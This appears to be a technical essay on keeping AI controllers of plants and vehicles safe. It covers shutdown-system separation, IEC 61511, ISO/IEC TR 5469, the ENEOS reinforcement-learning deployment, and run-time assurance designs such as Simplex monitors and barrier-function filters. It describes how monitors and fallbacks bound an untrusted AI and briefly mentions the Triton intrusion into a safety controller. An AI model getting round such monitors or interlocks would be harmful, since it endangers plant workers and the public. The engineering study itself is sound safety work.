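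Stopping earlier in the test might not have helped. The operators had disabled an automatic shutdown that would have acted when the turbine stopped. In 1986 the group thought this shutdown would have saved the reactor, but by 1992 the group had concluded that it might well have destroyed the reactor slightly sooner, because it would have sent the same rods into the same core. The outcome depended on where the rods were when the command came, since rods already partly inserted would have begun to reduce the power at once.

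Engineers discovered the flaw in 1983 at the Ignalina plant in Lithuania, more than two years before the accident. Chornobyl NPP's *Reasons and scale of the accident* says that tests in December of that year also documented it at the unit that later exploded. The chief design engineer told the other RBMK plants and promised changes, but did not make them. According to the IAEA's group, people widely believed that the conditions under which the effect mattered would never occur. A stop function needs testing in such conditions, because people are most likely to use it when the system has left its normal range.

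### Fusion: bringing down a plasma

A *tokamak* is a ring-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold plasma, a gas so hot that electrons have separated from its atoms. Researchers hope to use tokamaks to produce energy by fusion. An electric current of thousands or millions of amperes runs through the plasma and helps to confine it. If the plasma becomes unstable, it can collapse abruptly in a *disruption*, which releases the plasma's energy into the machine and can damage it. The energy in the current's magnetic field grows with the square of the current, so disruptions become a worse problem as tokamaks get more powerful.

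Operators therefore lower the current gradually, in a *ramp-down*. This is risky too, as Wang, Pau and colleagues (2025), in *Learning Plasma Dynamics and Robust Rampdown Trajectories with Predict-First Experiments at TCV*, explain. One danger is the Greenwald limit, which concerns the ratio

f = n × π × a² / I

where n is the plasma's density in units of 10²⁰ particles per cubic metre, a is the radius of the plasma's cross-section in metres and I is the current in millions of amperes. Disruptions become likely as f approaches 1. Suppose that f is 0.6 and the operators halve the current in an instant. The particles take time to leave, so the density has hardly changed and f jumps to 1.2. If the operators instead try to make room by shrinking the plasma quickly, they can set off other instabilities, and a tall plasma can drift up or down into the wall.

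In a recent high-performance campaign at the Joint European Torus (JET) in England, most disruptions occurred while operators were ending the plasma. Raising the current from 3 to 3.5 million amperes increased the share of disrupted runs from about 20 to about 50 percent.

Other researchers had already used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error, to control plasmas in real time. Wang and colleagues used it to plan the ramp-down in advance, which they consider easier to apply where safety is critical. They first trained a model to predict how plasma behaves during a ramp-down in TCV, a smaller tokamak in Lausanne. The model combines known equations for energy and particles with neural networks for the parts that physicists cannot calculate well. The training data covered 311 ramp-downs. Only five were from the high-performance conditions the team cared about,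 and all five were incomplete.

The model can simulate about 10,000 ramp-downs a second on one graphics processor. A learning algorithm used it to search for the fastest way to reduce the current to 40,000 amperes and the stored heat to 0.5 kilojoules without a disruption. The algorithm could adjust the current, the heating and the plasma's shape. All the plans it found cut the heating sharply at first and then more slowly. The researchers programmed the plans into TCV's ordinary control system by hand, so no learning algorithm made decisions during the ramp-downs.

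The original ramp-down had ended in disruptions at about 80,000 amperes and 4 kilojoules. The first optimised plan reached the target, although the machine did not follow the planned shape well. A later attempt failed because a small error in the gap between the plasma and the wall made the plasma about ten times as unstable. The researchers added such errors to the simulations and trained again. On the final day, all four ramp-downs got below the target current. Two started from 170,000 amperes instead of the usual 140,000, a condition for which the team had no ramp-down data. One of those two succeeded even though part of the heating failed and an instability appeared that the model did not include.

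This evidence is promising but limited, because there were only nine attempts, two of which were used to fix a software problem. The improvement in stored energy is statistically significant with or without those two, but the improvement in current is significant only without them. The researchers also report that the worst 5 percent of the model's predictions can be far off. TCV can tolerate a failed attempt because its currents are about a twentieth of JET's. In a power plant, the plan would have to work from whatever state the plasma was in when something went wrong, and Wang and colleagues suggest preparing a library of ramp-downs or adjusting each ramp-down as it runs.

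### Shutting down in the right order

The CSB defines a start-up as a planned series of steps and a shutdown as the reverse series. Whoever halts the controller of a process like these has to set such a series going, and some of the equipment has to stay on until the end. For a batch that gives off heat, a reasonable order is:

1. Stop adding reactants and heat, but leave the stirrer and the cooling on. If the stirrer has already stopped, work out what has accumulated before restarting it.
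2. Keep the vents working. Hailwood recommends that they lead to a closed tank, because at Seveso the bursting disc protected the vessel by releasing its contents over the town.
3. Keep the instruments powered, with temperature sensors in each part of the vessel that could heat up separately.
4. If the temperature still rises, quench the batch.
5. Turn off the stirrer and the cooling only when the reaction is over or the batch is too cold to heat itself up again.

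The power for all this must come from a supply that the original fault could not disable. In 2007, a T2 Laboratories factory in Florida exploded, killing four people, after its cooling failed during a reaction. The cooling system had no backup, so a single fault could stop it.

The right sequence also depends on when the stop comes. At Seveso, a stop before the distillation could have left the batch as it was, but a stop during the distillation required a large amount of cold water. An AI model running such a plant may take steps in an unplanned order, which could leave the batch in a condition that has no written shutdown sequence. Engineers would therefore have to restrict the model to conditions that have one. They would also need a separate system to carry out the sequence, such as a safety instrumented system, which has its own sensors, logic and valves.

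Restarting needs similar care. In safety guidance for plant workers, CCPS warns that an emergency shutdown may leave valves and equipment in different positions than a normal shutdown would, and calls for a readiness review before any restart. If an AI model has only started the plant after normal shutdowns, its training data may not include those positions.

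## Why plants keep the shutdown system separate from the controller

Most process plants have two control systems. The *basic process control system* (BPCS) runs the plant from moment to moment, adjusting valves and heaters to keep temperatures, pressures and levels where the operators want them. In a large plant it is usually a distributed control system (DCS), a network of controllers and operator screens. The *safety instrumented system* (SIS) monitors a few measurements and brings the process to a safe state if one of them crosses a limit, which may not happen for years. IEC's *Functional safety* (2016), the second edition of the process industry's standard IEC 61511-1, sets out how to design, install and maintain a SIS so that people can trust it to do this.

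The SIS has its own sensors and valves, even though the BPCS already measures many of the same things, because many of the accidents the SIS exists to prevent begin with a BPCS failure. Protection that fails along with the BPCS can't prevent those accidents. This applies equally when an AI model takes over part of the BPCS's work.

### One trip, from sensor to valve

Suppose a BPCS keeps a reactor at 8 bar by adjusting its feed valve, and the vessel can withstand 15 bar. The BPCS's pressure sensor sticks at 7 bar. The BPCS opens the feed valve further to make up the difference, and the real pressure climbs. At 12 bar the SIS acts:

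1. Three pressure sensors that the BPCS does not use send their readings to the SIS's own computer, the *logic solver*.
2. The logic solver compares each reading with the 12 bar limit. If at least two of the three are above it, the logic solver starts a *trip*, an automatic shutdown.
3. It cuts the current to a small solenoid valve. This releases the air from a fail-closed shut-off valve in the feed pipe, and the valve closes. A broken wire or a power failure has the same effect.
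4. The shut-off valve stays closed until a person resets it, even if the pressure falls.

The shut-off valve is in the same pipe as the feed valve, so closing it stops the flow regardless of what the basic process control system commands. If the pressure takes 30 seconds to rise from 12 to 15 bar, the four steps have to finish well within that time. If the reaction can run away, the safety instrumented system also has to carry out the rest of the shutdown sequence.

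The second step is called *voting*. Suppose each sensor has a 1 percent chance of being stuck low, which hides a real emergency, and a 1 percent chance of being stuck high, which looks like one. If the sensors fail independently, the voting rule has a large effect.

| Votes needed for a trip | Chance of missing an emergency | Chance of a false trip |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 1 of 2 | 0.01% | 2% |
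| 2 of 2 | 2% | 0.01% |
| 2 of 3 | 0.03% | 0.03% |

Two out of three is a common choice because it does well on both counts.

### Integrity levels

A *demand* is an occasion when the SIS has to act, and the *probability of failure on demand* (PFD) is the chance that it doesn't. Engineers sort safety functions into four *safety integrity levels* (SILs) by their average PFD.

| Level | Probability of failure on demand | Reduction in risk |
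|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 0.01 to 0.1 | 10 to 100 times |
| SIL 2 | 0.001 to 0.01 | 100 to 1,000 times |
| SIL 3 | 0.0001 to 0.001 | 1,000 to 10,000 times |
| SIL 4 | 0.00001 to 0.0001 | 10,000 to 100,000 times |

These bands apply to functions that act no more than about once a year. For functions that act more often, such as a machine's emergency stop, engineers use the rate of dangerous failures per hour.

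The level applies to the whole chain from sensor to valve, and the valve is often the weakest part. A shut-off valve that has stood open for months can stick without anyone noticing. Suppose it sticks once in 50 years on average and technicians test it every year. Each failure goes unnoticed for about half a year, so the valve is stuck 1 percent of the time and its PFD is 0.01. With a test every five years, the PFD would be about 0.05. The three voting sensors contribute only 0.0003, so testing the valve more often would improve this SIS much more than a more sophisticated logic solver would.

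### What IEC 61511 requires

The first reason to separate the two systems is to reduce common-cause and systematic failures, according to guidance slides from the 61508 Association (2017), an industry group. In a *common-cause failure*, a single cause disables two or more protections that were assumed to fail separately. A *systematic failure* comes from a mistake in design or procedure, so every copy of the equipment shares the same fault.

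IEC 61511 is less strict about separation than its reputation. If a plant's owner does not build the controller (the basic process control system, or BPCS) to the same standard as the shutdown system (the safety instrumented system, or SIS), the BPCS must be independent enough that it cannot compromise the SIS. The two may exchange information. They may also share a sensor or valve whose failure would both upset the process and disable the protection, but only if an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. In a podcast on the standard, the safety consultancy Kenexis calls this "immediate backpedaling" on separation and adds that a shared valve in a fired heater must meet the highest safety integrity level (SIL) of any function that uses it.

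The standard sets firmer limits on how much credit an ordinary BPCS can get. Engineers may count it as a protection layer in some circumstances, but for no more than a tenfold reduction in risk. They also cannot assume it fails dangerously less often than once in 100,000 hours (about 11 years), however good its record.

### When one fault disables both layers

Suppose controller failures create a hazard 0.1 times a year, close to the lowest rate the standard lets engineers assume. If the SIS fails on 1 demand in 100, accidents occur 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 times a year, or once in 1,000 years.

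That multiplication is valid only if the two systems fail independently. Let *c* be the share of controller failures that also disable the SIS. The accident rate is then

accidents per year = D × (*c* + (1 − *c*) × PFD)

where D is the number of hazards the controller creates per year. With *c* at 5 percent, the rate is 0.1 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01), or about 0.006. That is one accident in 168 years, six times as many as before.

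Buying a better SIS would not help much. With a PFD of 0.001 instead of 0.01, the rate falls only from 0.006 to 0.005, because most of the accidents come from shared failures. Reducing *c* from 5 to 1 percent, with the original SIS, lowers the rate to 0.002. An owner with a limited budget should therefore look first for what the two systems share.

| What the systems share | How one fault reaches both |
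|---|---|
| Sensor | A false reading misleads the controller and hides the result from the SIS |
| Network | A faulty device or an intruder can interfere with both |
| Engineering workstation | Whoever can reprogram the BPCS from it can also reprogram the SIS |
| Power or compressed air | An outage stops both, which is harmless only if the SIS's valves then move to the safe position |
| People | One technician miscalibrates both sets of sensors, or bypasses a trip and forgets to restore it |

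A 2017 attack on a petrochemical plant in Saudi Arabia showed why a shutdown system needs network separation as well as separate hardware. Intruders moved through the plant's networks to a workstation used for programming the safety instrumented system (SIS), and from there put malicious software, now known as Triton, on the safety controllers. The plant had separate safety hardware, but the intruders could reach it over the network. They were discovered because some of the controllers detected an inconsistency and shut the process down, apparently before the intruders meant anything to happen.

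The arithmetic for two-out-of-three voting has the same weakness. Three identical sensors from one production batch, calibrated by the same person on the same afternoon, can all be wrong together, and voting then offers little protection.

### AI control of working plants

The best-documented case is a distillation column that purifies butadiene at the ENEOS Materials plant in Yokkaichi, Japan. Operators used to adjust two of its valves by hand about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while using as much waste heat as possible. Yokogawa, which makes control systems, trained a model by reinforcement learning on a simulator of the column. For six months the model only recommended settings, and operators typed the ones they accepted into the DCS. In January 2022 it began controlling the valves directly, at first for 35 days. Yokogawa (2023) reported almost a year of stable operation,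 with 40 percent less steam than under manual control. By 2026 the model had been in use for more than four years, according to *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, a Yokogawa-sponsored article in Control Global.

Several protections stayed outside the model. Engineers put rule-based limits on what it could do and left the DCS's alarms, interlocks and other safety systems active. Operators can also turn the model off and return to ordinary DCS control. Plant staff quoted in Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine* mention the safety instrumentation and the option of stopping the model when asked whether they had worried about the AI. During the 35 days, though, operators phoned several times to ask whether they could stop it, because it moved the valves in ways they hadn't thought of.

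Four years without a model-related problem is a good record, but it is too short to show that dangerous failures are rare. If no dangerous failure occurs in four years, the true rate could still be as high as 0.75 a year, at 95 percent confidence. To show from operating experience alone that the rate is below 0.1 a year, the plant would have to run the model unchanged for 30 years without a dangerous failure, but ENEOS is already working on a new version. The evidence for the plant's safety therefore has to come mainly from the protections around the model.

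The fallback also needs attention, because operators who haven't adjusted the two valves by hand for four years may be out of practice.

In October 2025, Gas Processing News' *Aramco and Yokogawa commission multiple autonomous control AI agents* reported that several coordinated agents were controlling the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. In early results, the plant used 10 to 15 percent less steam and amine, the chemical that absorbs the gases. Yokogawa connected the agents to the plant's production control system "to leverage the safety functions of the existing plant". This description does not make clear how many of those functions are in a separate safety instrumented system (SIS) and how many are in the same control system as the agents.

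A proof of concept at Borouge's petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi gives AI a role closer to the safety layers. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition to deliver autonomous control room operations* (2026) describes agents that detect abnormal situations and resolve them on the operator's behalf. Safety analyses often count an operator's response to an alarm as a separate layer and typically assume it stops nine upsets in ten. If one AI platform both ran the process and responded to the alarms, a single fault could defeat both layers, and up to ten times as many upsets would reach the SIS.

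Other companies keep the AI out of the control loop. At Evonik's Oxeno business, a system trained on more than a million simulated operating scenarios recommends settings for separating 1-butene, and a human operator makes the final decision. In its first applications, the system reduced steam use per unit of product by about 6 percent. This figure isn't comparable with the 40 percent at Yokkaichi, because the processes and starting points differ, but a plant can save some steam without giving the AI direct control.

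### AI inside the safety function

Putting AI in the safety instrumented system (SIS) is harder to justify than putting it in the basic process control system (BPCS), because someone then has to demonstrate a probability of failure on demand for the AI. The main international guidance is ISO/IEC TR 5469, a technical report reproduced in the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It notes that mature safety standards do not cover AI and that some forbid it. It also gives an example scheme for classifying each use of AI by how close it comes to the safety function.

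| Usage level | Where the AI is |
|---|---|
| A1, A2 | Inside the safety system, making its decisions (A1) or only supporting them, for instance with diagnostics (A2) |
| B1, B2 | Used only while engineers develop the safety system |
| C | Outside the safety function but able to affect it indirectly |
| D | Outside the safety function and segregated so that it cannot affect it |

A second scale classifies the technology. Engineers can develop and check Class I technology with existing safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, and Class III has no known adequate methods. Deep learning models usually belong to Class II or III. At the time of publication, D was the only level with an accepted way to use Class III technology. It is also the only level at which a model may keep learning while in operation.

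An AI controller may belong in level C, even though level D looks like the obvious choice. TR 5469 gives, as an example of level C, an AI technique that changes how often the safety system has to act, and a model that runs a distillation column can do this. If the model saves energy by operating the column nearer to its limits and raises the demand rate (D in the accident formula) from 0.1 to 0.5 a year, accidents become five times as frequent even though the SIS is unchanged. An owner who claims level D for such a controller should have to show that the demand rate has not risen.

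Level D is easier to defend for a tool that only informs people. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) assigns that level to a system that helps operators understand where leaking hydrogen may spread. The emergency shutdown runs on a conventional logic solver, independent of the AI.

The B levels matter more now that AI writes so much software. If engineers use the same model to write the control program and the safety logic, both can contain the same misunderstanding of the process, which is a common-cause failure even if the two programs run on separate computers.

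ISO/IEC TS 22440, a successor to TR 5469, is under development. TR 5469 only describes methods, but the first part of the successor will set requirements, according to DIN's *Artificial intelligence*. These requirements will also cover conventional safety functions that protect an AI-controlled system, which is the arrangement at Yokkaichi. The comment period on a committee draft of the third part, ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, closed in April 2026.

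Government agencies have been more direct. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all, issued joint guidance in December 2025 on AI in *operational technology*, the computers that control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025) says that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" there, because it may be unreliable and can make things up. For AI that controls equipment, the agencies recommend:

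- limiting active control without a human in the loop, since problems can escalate before operators notice them;
- setting thresholds at which the plant goes back to conventional automation or manual control;
- adding the AI's failures, and ways to bypass or replace it, to existing safety procedures;
- maintaining the manual skills that operators need when the AI is unavailable.

The guidance is voluntary, and its preferred designs send data out of the plant's network to the AI without giving the AI persistent access back in. This suits an advisory system like Evonik's, but a model that moves valves needs a path for its commands. The best an owner can do is end that path at the BPCS, with no route from there to the SIS or its workstation.

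### Objections to strict separation

Separation costs money because a second set of sensors and valves needs maintenance and testing for decades. Suppliers also sell integrated systems in which the BPCS and SIS share networks and screens. The 61508 Association wrote its guidance to help buyers recognise where such integration weakens the protection. Sharing a screen that only displays the SIS's readings adds little risk, but sharing the workstation that programs both systems is not worth the savings if it raises *c* by even one percentage point, since that alone would double the accident rate in the example above.

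False trips are a more serious objection, because each one adds a risky restart. Suppose a SIS trips falsely once every two years, and one restart in 500 leads to an accident. That adds 0.001 accidents a year, as many as the SIS fails to prevent in the example with independent failures. Adding trips or lowering their limits can therefore make a plant less safe. Better voting and better-chosen limits can reduce false trips. Connecting the SIS to the BPCS would do so only if the BPCS could block a trip, in which case it could also block a real one.

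Safety logic can also fail to account for context. A limit that suits normal operation may be wrong during start-up, so operators bypass the trip. At Fukushima, the logic that closed Condenser A's valves could not distinguish a broken pipe from a loss of its own power. An AI model with access to all the plant's data might handle such situations better than a fixed threshold.

Engineers can give the SIS some context without giving the AI control over it. They can program a few operating phases with different limits, have the SIS confirm the phase with its own sensors, and make every bypass expire automatically. These measures won't cover every situation. An AI's judgement would be most useful in the remaining cases, but those are also the rarest, so they provide the least data for training and testing the model.

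A compromise is to let the AI request a trip but never block, delay or bypass one. A faulty model could not then prevent a shutdown, but it could still cause unnecessary ones. At one accident per 500 restarts, a model that requested two needless trips a year would add 0.004 accidents a year, four times the 0.001 that the independent SIS fails to prevent. Before giving a model this authority, engineers would need to measure its false alarms in the running plant, with its connection to the trip disabled.

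## Switching from a learned controller to a proven fallback in time

A process plant's shutdown system can often make the plant safe by closing a valve. A car at speed or an aircraft in flight must still be steered, so its fallback has to be a second controller. This controller can be much less capable than the AI model it replaces, but it has to take over while it can still keep the vehicle safe. *Run-time assurance* is the practice of monitoring an untrusted controller as it operates and switching to a trusted fallback before the system becomes unsafe.

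The approach suits AI because the safety argument doesn't depend on how the AI works. Engineers verify the monitor and the fallback, and don't have to repeat that work when someone retrains the main controller (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems*, 2021).

### The Simplex architecture

Lui Sha, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois, described the best-known design, the Simplex architecture, in 2001. Sha's principle was to use simple, verifiable software to control complex software. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha illustrates this with sorting a list. A fast, unverified program sorts the list first. It is allowed to rearrange the items but not change them, and a simple checker then goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If the fast program is wrong or takes too long,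 a slow program that engineers have proved correct sorts the list instead, so the result is always correct regardless of what did the fast sorting.

A control command is harder to check than a sorted list, because often nobody can say what the correct command would have been. Simplex therefore checks only whether the fallback could still cope with the result:

1. The high-performance controller, which may be a neural network, proposes a command.
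2. The monitor predicts the state the system would be in after carrying out that command for one control interval.
3. If the fallback could keep the system safe from that state, the switch sends the command to the actuators.
4. Otherwise, the switch sends the fallback's command.

Boeing's 777 has a similar arrangement. Its normal flight controller is complex and was introduced with the aircraft, while its secondary controller uses control laws from the older 747. Sha explains that the normal controller should keep the aircraft within the conditions that the secondary one can handle.

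The safety proof also covers the computer that runs the controller, monitor and fallback. Faults in the complex software must not be able to corrupt the monitor or the fallback, and both must run on time. If a neural network can use up the processor's capacity, even a correct fallback may run too late.

### The last moment to switch

A fallback's *recoverable set* contains all the states from which it can still keep the system safe. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) distinguishes these from *admissible* states, which only have to satisfy the safety limits now. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. Its state is admissible because it hasn't hit anything, but no brakes could stop it in time. The condition for stopping a humanoid robot, T_stop < T_fail, similarly determines whether the robot's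 state is recoverable under one particular stopping policy.

Suppose a car is driving towards a stationary obstacle at speed v, and its fallback controller slows it at a rate b. The car stops within v²/(2b), so its state is recoverable if the obstacle is at least that far away. At 10 m/s, with braking at 5 m/s², the car needs 10 metres to stop.

The monitor and the brakes also take time to react. If the delay t is 0.2 seconds and the speed stays constant meanwhile, the car travels another 2 metres:

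d = v × t + v²/(2b) = 2 + 10 = 12 metres

This is still too short if the AI might accelerate during the delay. At an acceleration a of 5 m/s², the car covers 2.1 metres in those 0.2 seconds and reaches 11 m/s before the brakes act:

d = v × t + ½ × a × t² + (v + a × t)²/(2b) = 2 + 0.1 + 12.1 = 14.2 metres

Most of the extra distance comes from braking from the higher speed. The delay must include the wait for the monitor's next check, because the AI could start accelerating just after the previous one.

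If the monitor waited until the obstacle was 5 metres away instead of switching at 14.2 metres, the car would hit it at 8.4 m/s even if the AI had not accelerated. The monitor therefore switches before a passenger would see anything wrong. At 14.2 metres, the road is clear for three car lengths, and the AI may have been about to brake by itself.

*Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017) describes the general form of this test, which assumes that the complex controller runs for one interval and the fallback runs from then on. If the car's current state passes, the car will still be recoverable at the next check, when the monitor repeats the test. A car that starts in the recoverable set therefore stays in it.

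### Fallbacks that have to keep moving

A fixed-wing aircraft can't stop in the air, but it can circle. In a level turn, the vertical part of the wings' lift carries the weight and the horizontal part pulls the aircraft towards the centre of the circle. This gives a radius of

r = v²/(g × tan φ)

where g is the acceleration due to gravity and φ is the bank angle. At 50 m/s and 30 degrees, r is about 440 metres and one lap takes 55 seconds. The fallback needs clear airspace nearly 900 metres across, and room to roll into the turn.

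Hobbs and colleagues call such a refuge a *backup set*, a group of states in which the fallback can keep the system safe indefinitely. For a car, these are places where it can stand still. An aircraft can circle only while it has fuel. If the state includes fuel, the aircraft stops being recoverable when it has too little left to reach a runway and land, however well it is circling. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) similarly notes that checking each of a car's manoeuvres for collisions doesn't ensure that the car can finish its trip on its remaining budget.

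In a steady wind of 10 m/s, an aircraft that circled by only holding a 30-degree bank would drift about 550 metres with every lap, so near mountains the fallback also has to know its position and correct for the wind.

A state is an *inevitable collision state* if every possible path from it leads to a collision. *Safe Low-Altitude Navigation in Steep Terrain with Fixed-Wing Aerial Vehicles* (2024) uses this idea for aircraft flying among mountains. Suppose an aircraft enters a closed valley too steep to climb out of, and its fallback is to circle at a 30-degree bank, with a radius of about 450 metres. If the valley is 600 metres wide, the circle doesn't fit, so the fallback can't save the aircraft. The aircraft may not be in an inevitable collision state yet, because a 60-degree bank would reduce the radius to about 150 metres. Further in, where the valley is too narrow for any turn, a crash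 is certain even if it is still a minute away.

An aircraft can stay out of such valleys by starting each stretch of flight only when it has a verified escape path from the end of that stretch. The planner first searches for a path from there to a free holding circle, and a checker compares the path with the map. If the path is clear, the aircraft flies the stretch and stores the path. Otherwise, it flies the path it stored last time.

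Because a checked path is always stored, the program that searches for paths can fail without endangering the aircraft. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues used this in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) to drop the requirement that engineers prove the fallback safe in advance. Their case studies include groups of simulated F-16s that avoided collisions even though their neural network controllers occasionally gave unsafe commands. Automatic ground-collision avoidance, which takes over from a fighter pilot about to hit the ground, also works by predicting its own recovery manoeuvre.

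### Correcting a command instead of replacing it

A Simplex switch is abrupt. The AI has full control until the car is 14.2 metres from the obstacle, and then the fallback brakes as hard as it can. A *control barrier function* lets a filter intervene more gently. It is a function h of the system's state that is positive inside the safe set and zero at its edge. The filter allows only commands for which

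dh/dt ≥ −α × h

where α is a positive number that the engineers choose. Far from the edge, h may fall quickly. At the edge it may not fall at all.

For the car, h can be the distance left over after full braking, d − v²/(2b). If u is the commanded acceleration, h changes at the rate −v × (1 + u/b), and the condition becomes

u ≤ b × (α × h/v − 1)

With the same speed and brakes as before, no delay, and α set to 1 per second, the filter allows the following.

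| Distance to obstacle | h | Highest acceleration allowed |
|---|---|---|
| 30 m | 20 m | +5 m/s² |
| 20 m | 10 m | 0 |
| 15 m | 5 m | −2.5 m/s² |
| 10 m | 0 | −5 m/s² |

The filter then picks the allowed command closest to the one the AI proposed. A larger α lets the car brake later and harder.

Finding a suitable h is the difficult part. The distance d alone would not work because the accelerator changes distance only by first changing speed, so the condition would place no limit on u. Engineers also have to show that in every safe state, the brakes and motor can deliver at least one allowed command. *Physical AI* points out that the filter needs its own fallback in case the calculation fails to find such a command in time.

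### Calculating what is recoverable

*Reachability analysis* works out which states a system can get into or stay out of. One version, Hamilton–Jacobi reachability, calculates for every state how far from failure the best possible control could keep the system. The states with a non-negative result form the largest possible safe set. The calculation requires the equations of motion and the limits of the actuators.

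It also needs a lot of memory, because the computer usually works on a grid of states. Wang, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions*, describe a simple racing car with five numbers for its position, heading, speed and turn rate. With 100 grid points for each number, the grid has 10 billion states, which a large computer can handle. A drone typically needs 12 numbers, which would give 10²⁴ states.

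For systems that large, the tutorial recommends training a neural network to approximate the safe set, but the network's answers are not guaranteed to be correct. A *false unsafe* answer only makes the system more cautious, while a *false safe* answer can cause an accident. Engineers can test the network by simulating the fallback from randomly chosen states that the network rates as safe. About 1,400 runs without a failure would show that fewer than 1 percent of such states lead to one, with less than a one-in-a-million chance that the sample was misleading. The test can still miss the worst state, and an AI controller may visit dangerous states more often than random sampling does.

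Another solution is to calculate less. *An Empirical Analysis of the Use of Real-Time Reachability* (2022) describes a system that calculates, as an autonomous vehicle drives, the area it could reach within a short time. If that area overlaps an obstacle or the area another vehicle could reach, the safety controller takes over.

All these methods assume that the system starts in a safe state and that the monitor knows that state accurately, and each makes other assumptions.

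| Method | The guarantee also needs |
|---|---|
| Simplex switch | A fallback proven for the whole recoverable set, and a known longest delay |
| Stored escape trajectory | A correct map, and a vehicle able to follow the stored path |
| Barrier function | Accurate equations of motion, and an allowed command in every safe state |
| Reachability analysis | Accurate equations, limits on disturbances, and few enough variables to calculate |

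### The aviation standard ASTM F3269

ASTM F3269, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), is a run-time assurance standard that manufacturers of unmanned aircraft can use when they seek approval for functions that conventional methods can't certify. ASTM lists this second edition as active. The untrusted part may be a machine-learning model or a commercial product with no aviation pedigree. The parts around it are an input manager that checks sensor data, a safety monitor, a switch and at least one *recovery function*, the standard's term for a fallback. These parts must meet the level of assurance that a safety assessment requires.

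Designers set two limits. The aircraft must never cross the outer one, and the monitor switches to the fallback at the inner one. In the car example, the obstacle is the outer limit and 14.2 metres is the inner one. Designers have to account for every delay between the sensor reading and the end of the recovery. After a switch, the aircraft may return to normal operation or remain between the two limits under the fallback's control. If it crosses the outer limit, the run-time assurance system has failed.

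The standard also requires designers to calculate the *coverage*, the conditions in which a monitor and its fallback both work. If the monitor works at altitudes up to 3,000 metres and the fallback in winds up to 15 m/s, the system may operate only within both limits. This requirement is useful for AI because developers may be tempted to use a model in conditions that it handles well but the fallback doesn't.

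F3269 is weaker on duration because it defines a safe state as one in which the aircraft is "within acceptable limits", without specifying how long it must stay there. An aircraft circling with ten minutes of fuel left could meet that definition.

Fallbacks can also conflict with each other. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to both hit the ground and leave its permitted area. If separate systems handle the two dangers, avoiding the ground first may take the aircraft across the boundary. F3269 requires an order of priority but lets the designer choose it.

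### Experiments with learned controllers

The most detailed recent results come from a simulated drone. In *Aero-VPA*, Lee (2026) trained a neural network to fly a quadcopter through forests using a forward-facing camera. The first version, which imitated an expert program, gave commands within 0.02 to 0.04 m/s of the expert's on recorded flights. It still failed all 60 missions, because it had mostly learned to repeat its last command. Further training, in which the expert corrected the network's own flights, raised its success rate to 21.1 percent.

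Lee then added a shield with no learned parts. It keeps a record of obstacles that appeared on camera in the past 15 seconds and changes commands that would bring the drone too close to one. If the drone gets too close anyway, the shield flies it back the way it came. Lee flew the same 180 missions with and without the shield.

| Outcome | Without shield | With shield |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 21.1% | 52.2% |
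| Crash | 72.2% | 22.2% |
| Ran out of time | 2.8% | 23.3% |

The shield prevented most crashes, but more than one mission in five still ended in a crash, at average speeds no faster than a brisk walk. Many more missions ran out of time. Running out of time is better than crashing, but a real drone that can't find its way out still has to land before its battery is empty.

In a trial of the shield's first version, the shield had taken over and was flying the drone in 10 of 11 crashes. In 8 of those 10, the drone hit an obstacle beside or behind its camera, which covers only 73 degrees. The learned controllers often put the drone in situations where the fallback had little information to work with. Between 26 and 36 percent of their decisions sent the drone where the camera couldn't see or had no valid depth reading, compared with under 4 percent of the expert's.

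Ground robots have done better at easier tasks. In *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025), a controller trained by reinforcement learning steered a robot along set paths, and Simplex had to keep it within 0.9 metres of them. On one path the monitor apparently never needed to intervene. On a square path it switched to the fallback, and the robot stayed within the limit. The fallback then had to stay in control for 12.45 seconds, because rapid switching between two controllers can make a system unstable even if each is stable on its own.

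In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification*, Jäger, Friedrich and colleagues (2026) give the learned controller more freedom by providing several fallbacks. The system chooses between them and recalculates the recoverable region as the situation changes. It stayed safe when the researchers injected faults and when the main controller was a network trained to copy examples.

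Testing a monitor reveals little if it never has to intervene. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), a neural network drove a rover at no more than 1 m/s, too slowly for the speed limits near obstacles to matter. The researchers had to multiply the network's output to see how the safe controller handled dangerous speeds.

A learned policy can also keep proposing unsafe actions without any violations appearing in the log, because the filter keeps correcting them. *Who Earns the Safety?* (2026) therefore counts violations before and after filtering, and also tests the policy with one of its protections off. The count before filtering matters because each intervention is a demand on the fallback. If a software update makes the policy propose unsafe actions more often, accidents also become more frequent, as they would in a process plant, but the first may not happen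 for months.

### When the guarantee no longer holds

Hobbs and colleagues warn that a safety guarantee becomes invalid when the real system differs significantly from its model. If a wet road limits the car's braking to 2.5 m/s² and the monitor still switches at 14.2 metres, the car hits the obstacle at nearly 8 m/s. The monitor would need to switch at 26.3 metres. Always using that distance would keep the car safe on wet roads but make the AI slow down unnecessarily on dry ones. Adjusting it to the weather would require a reliable way to detect a wet road. Other road users cause similar errors. A pedestrian walking towards the car at 1.5 m/s adds 3.6 metres to the dry-road distance.

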